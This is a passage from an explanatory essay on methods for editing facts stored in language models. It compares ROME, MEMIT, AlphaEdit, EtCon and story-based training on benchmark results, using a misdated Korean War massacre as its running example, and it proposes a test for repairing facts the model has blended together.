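However, the negation test is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can attend only to earlier words, so even in ordinary recall it processes the name before it reaches the word "not". Small models also handle negation badly without any editing, as Olmo did with the question about Einstein. To show that editing causes the errors, researchers would need to ask negated questions about facts the same model learned in training and compare the error rates. Wiki-CounterFact is also a large exception to the claim that all methods collapse on all four test sets. The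 model gave the edited answer to only 4–8% of negated questions on that set, compared with 52–89% on the other three. Edits succeeded somewhat less often on Wiki-CounterFact, but that can't explain the gap.

The true-or-false result is harder to dismiss. It suggests that the edit left the old fact stored in the model and added a new response to one form of question.

### Letting the model write freely

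Many earlier tests gave edited models a good deal of help. They checked only whether the new answer had become more probable than the old one, or supplied the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, let the models write complete answers and had GPT-4.1 judge them. These are the results for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits, one after another, to facts from ZsRE:

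| Method | New fact given | New fact given when reworded | Unrelated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.8% | 2.4% | 38.6% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |
| AlphaEdit with consolidation | 50.4% | 38.7% | 5.4% |
| EtCon | 73.5% | 63.1% | 30.2% |

MEMIT scored 96.7% on GPT-J when it made all 10,000 edits in one batch. Its collapse here is consistent with that result, because a thousand separate rounds give the spillover far more opportunity to build up. Correcting only five facts about No Gun Ri would work much better than this table suggests.

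AlphaEdit is the best-known attempt to prevent spillover mathematically. It projects each change onto directions at right angles to the keys of existing facts, so ideally $p$ is zero for every fact it protects. But protecting one event makes a similar event harder to edit. If the keys for My Lai and No Gun Ri have length 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the part of No Gun Ri's key at right angles to My Lai's has a length of only $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$. An edit to No Gun Ri that protects My Lai can use only that part, so the change to the weights has to be about 2.3 times as large. Protecting more events shrinks the usable part further, and a larger change disturbs more of what the projection doesn't protect. AlphaEdit's success rate varied widely in the *EtCon* tests. On another set of facts, it was 61.0% with Llama and zero with Qwen2.5-7B.

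EtCon, short for "edit then consolidate", replaces the formula with two rounds of training. In the first, the model learns to give the new answer at the end of a chain of thought it wrote itself. This round changes only a few MLP layers and limits the size of each update. In the second round, consolidation, the model writes many complete answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that reach the new fact without contradicting themselves. Both rounds matter, and consolidation without any edit raised Llama's success only from 2.8% to 5.2%. It also couldn't repair Qwen after AlphaEdit had ruined it.

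The rewards also need to be chosen carefully. When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the reward for concise answers, the model started to add extra material, such as the old fact alongside the new one. A model that answered "1950 or 1968" would be doing much the same thing.

### Supplying a story with the fact

Reasoning makes the weakness of locate-then-edit methods worse. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) edited Qwen3-32B with plausible changes such as a new chief executive. Written reasoning usually helps a model retrieve a fact, but here it brought back the old one. After AlphaEdit, the model gave 96.5% of the new facts when it answered at once, but 17.5% when it reasoned first. With ROME, the figure fell from 90.3% to 5.3%.

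One method for editing facts starts with a short background story about the change. The model invents questions that can't be answered without the new fact, such as one about the slogan of the company that the new executive runs. One copy of the model answers with the story in its prompt, and another copy learns to give the same answers without it. After this training, Qwen3 gave 98.2% of the new facts when it reasoned first, and answered 99.0% of the questions that combined two or three of them. When it was trained only on direct questions, it answered 84.4% of the combined questions. Accuracy on neighboring facts fell from 97.0% to 95.4% after the edits, and the researchers noticed that the model sometimes applied a new fact where it didn't belong.

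Success fell when the researchers replaced the story with bare facts, apparently because the copy with the extra information treated them as odd, temporary instructions. Implausible facts were also harder to instill. After answer-only training on edits like "The official language of Japan is Swedish", the model recalled 72.3% of them when it reasoned, and in one case it called the new fact fictional and went back to the old one. Training on full reasoning raised recall to 97.9%.

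Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, studied edited models that state a new fact and then retract it, for example by writing that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then correcting this to Paris. To test whether bad editing was the cause, they forced an unedited Qwen2.5-7B to begin its answer with the new fact and then let it continue. It retracted the fact 95.6% of the time. When the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as an agreement to move the tower, the rate fell to 6.6%.

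The experiment shows that a model resists a fact that conflicts with the rest of its knowledge. The researchers see the 95.6% as a structural flaw in how editing inserts isolated facts, but the unedited model had learned that the tower is in Paris and was right to correct a false statement. A true correction should meet much less resistance. Korea, the 7th Cavalry and the refugees at the bridge all point to 1950, so reasoning might even strengthen an edit that gives that year.

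Their method, CODE, trains the story into the weights roughly as Gao's team does. On two-step questions, Qwen retracted 5.8% of the new facts, compared with 54.4% when the researchers left out the story. However, the story describes a cause, which suits a change of chief executive better than a corrected date. The model had wrongly dated No Gun Ri to 1968, and no event caused the change to 1950. A causal story would have to be invented, which would add a falsehood to the model. An accurate encyclopedia article about No Gun Ri would serve as the broader kind of background story.

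### What a successful edit proves

Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as support for their account of how models store facts, but they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, editing layer 6 can change the model's answer even if layer 6 had no role in storing the original fact.

The choice of layer doesn't depend on the particular fact either. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME's default for GPT-J as layer 6, chosen from averaged causal tracing results. That default is the same for facts about My Lai and facts about Beats Music.

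An edit can also succeed by outscoring the old fact without removing it. Many components add to the score of each candidate answer, and ROME adjusts the value it inserts until the new answer scores highest. In an invented example, the rest of the model gives 1968 a score of 3 and 1950 a score of 1, and the edited layer adds 4 to 1950. The model now outputs 1950, by 5 to 3. If a different wording or a long chain of thought cuts the edited layer's contribution to 1, 1950 scores only 2 and the model returns to 1968. This is consistent with the edited models that rejected their own new facts in true-or-false questions or dropped them while reasoning.

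A successful edit therefore shows that a layer *can* determine the answer. Failed edits may be more informative about storage. If correcting a fact about No Gun Ri reliably shifted the model's date for My Lai by about the share that $p$ predicts, but did not affect equally famous, dissimilar events, that would be good evidence that the representations of the two events overlap in that layer.

None of these studies tested ways to repair a blend of two events. Most replaced a true fact with a false one, or a fact about a real person with an invented update. The zsRE test did use true answers, but it didn't check whether GPT-J's original wrong answers were true of some other subject. A test of repairs would be fairly easy to run on an open model. Researchers would look for pairs of events where the model gives one event's date or death toll for the other, and correct the wrong detail by several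 methods, including training on an accurate article. They would then ask the model about both events, with and without reasoning first, and check every detail they hadn't meant to change. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented dates would be convenient to start with, since no outside knowledge can interfere.
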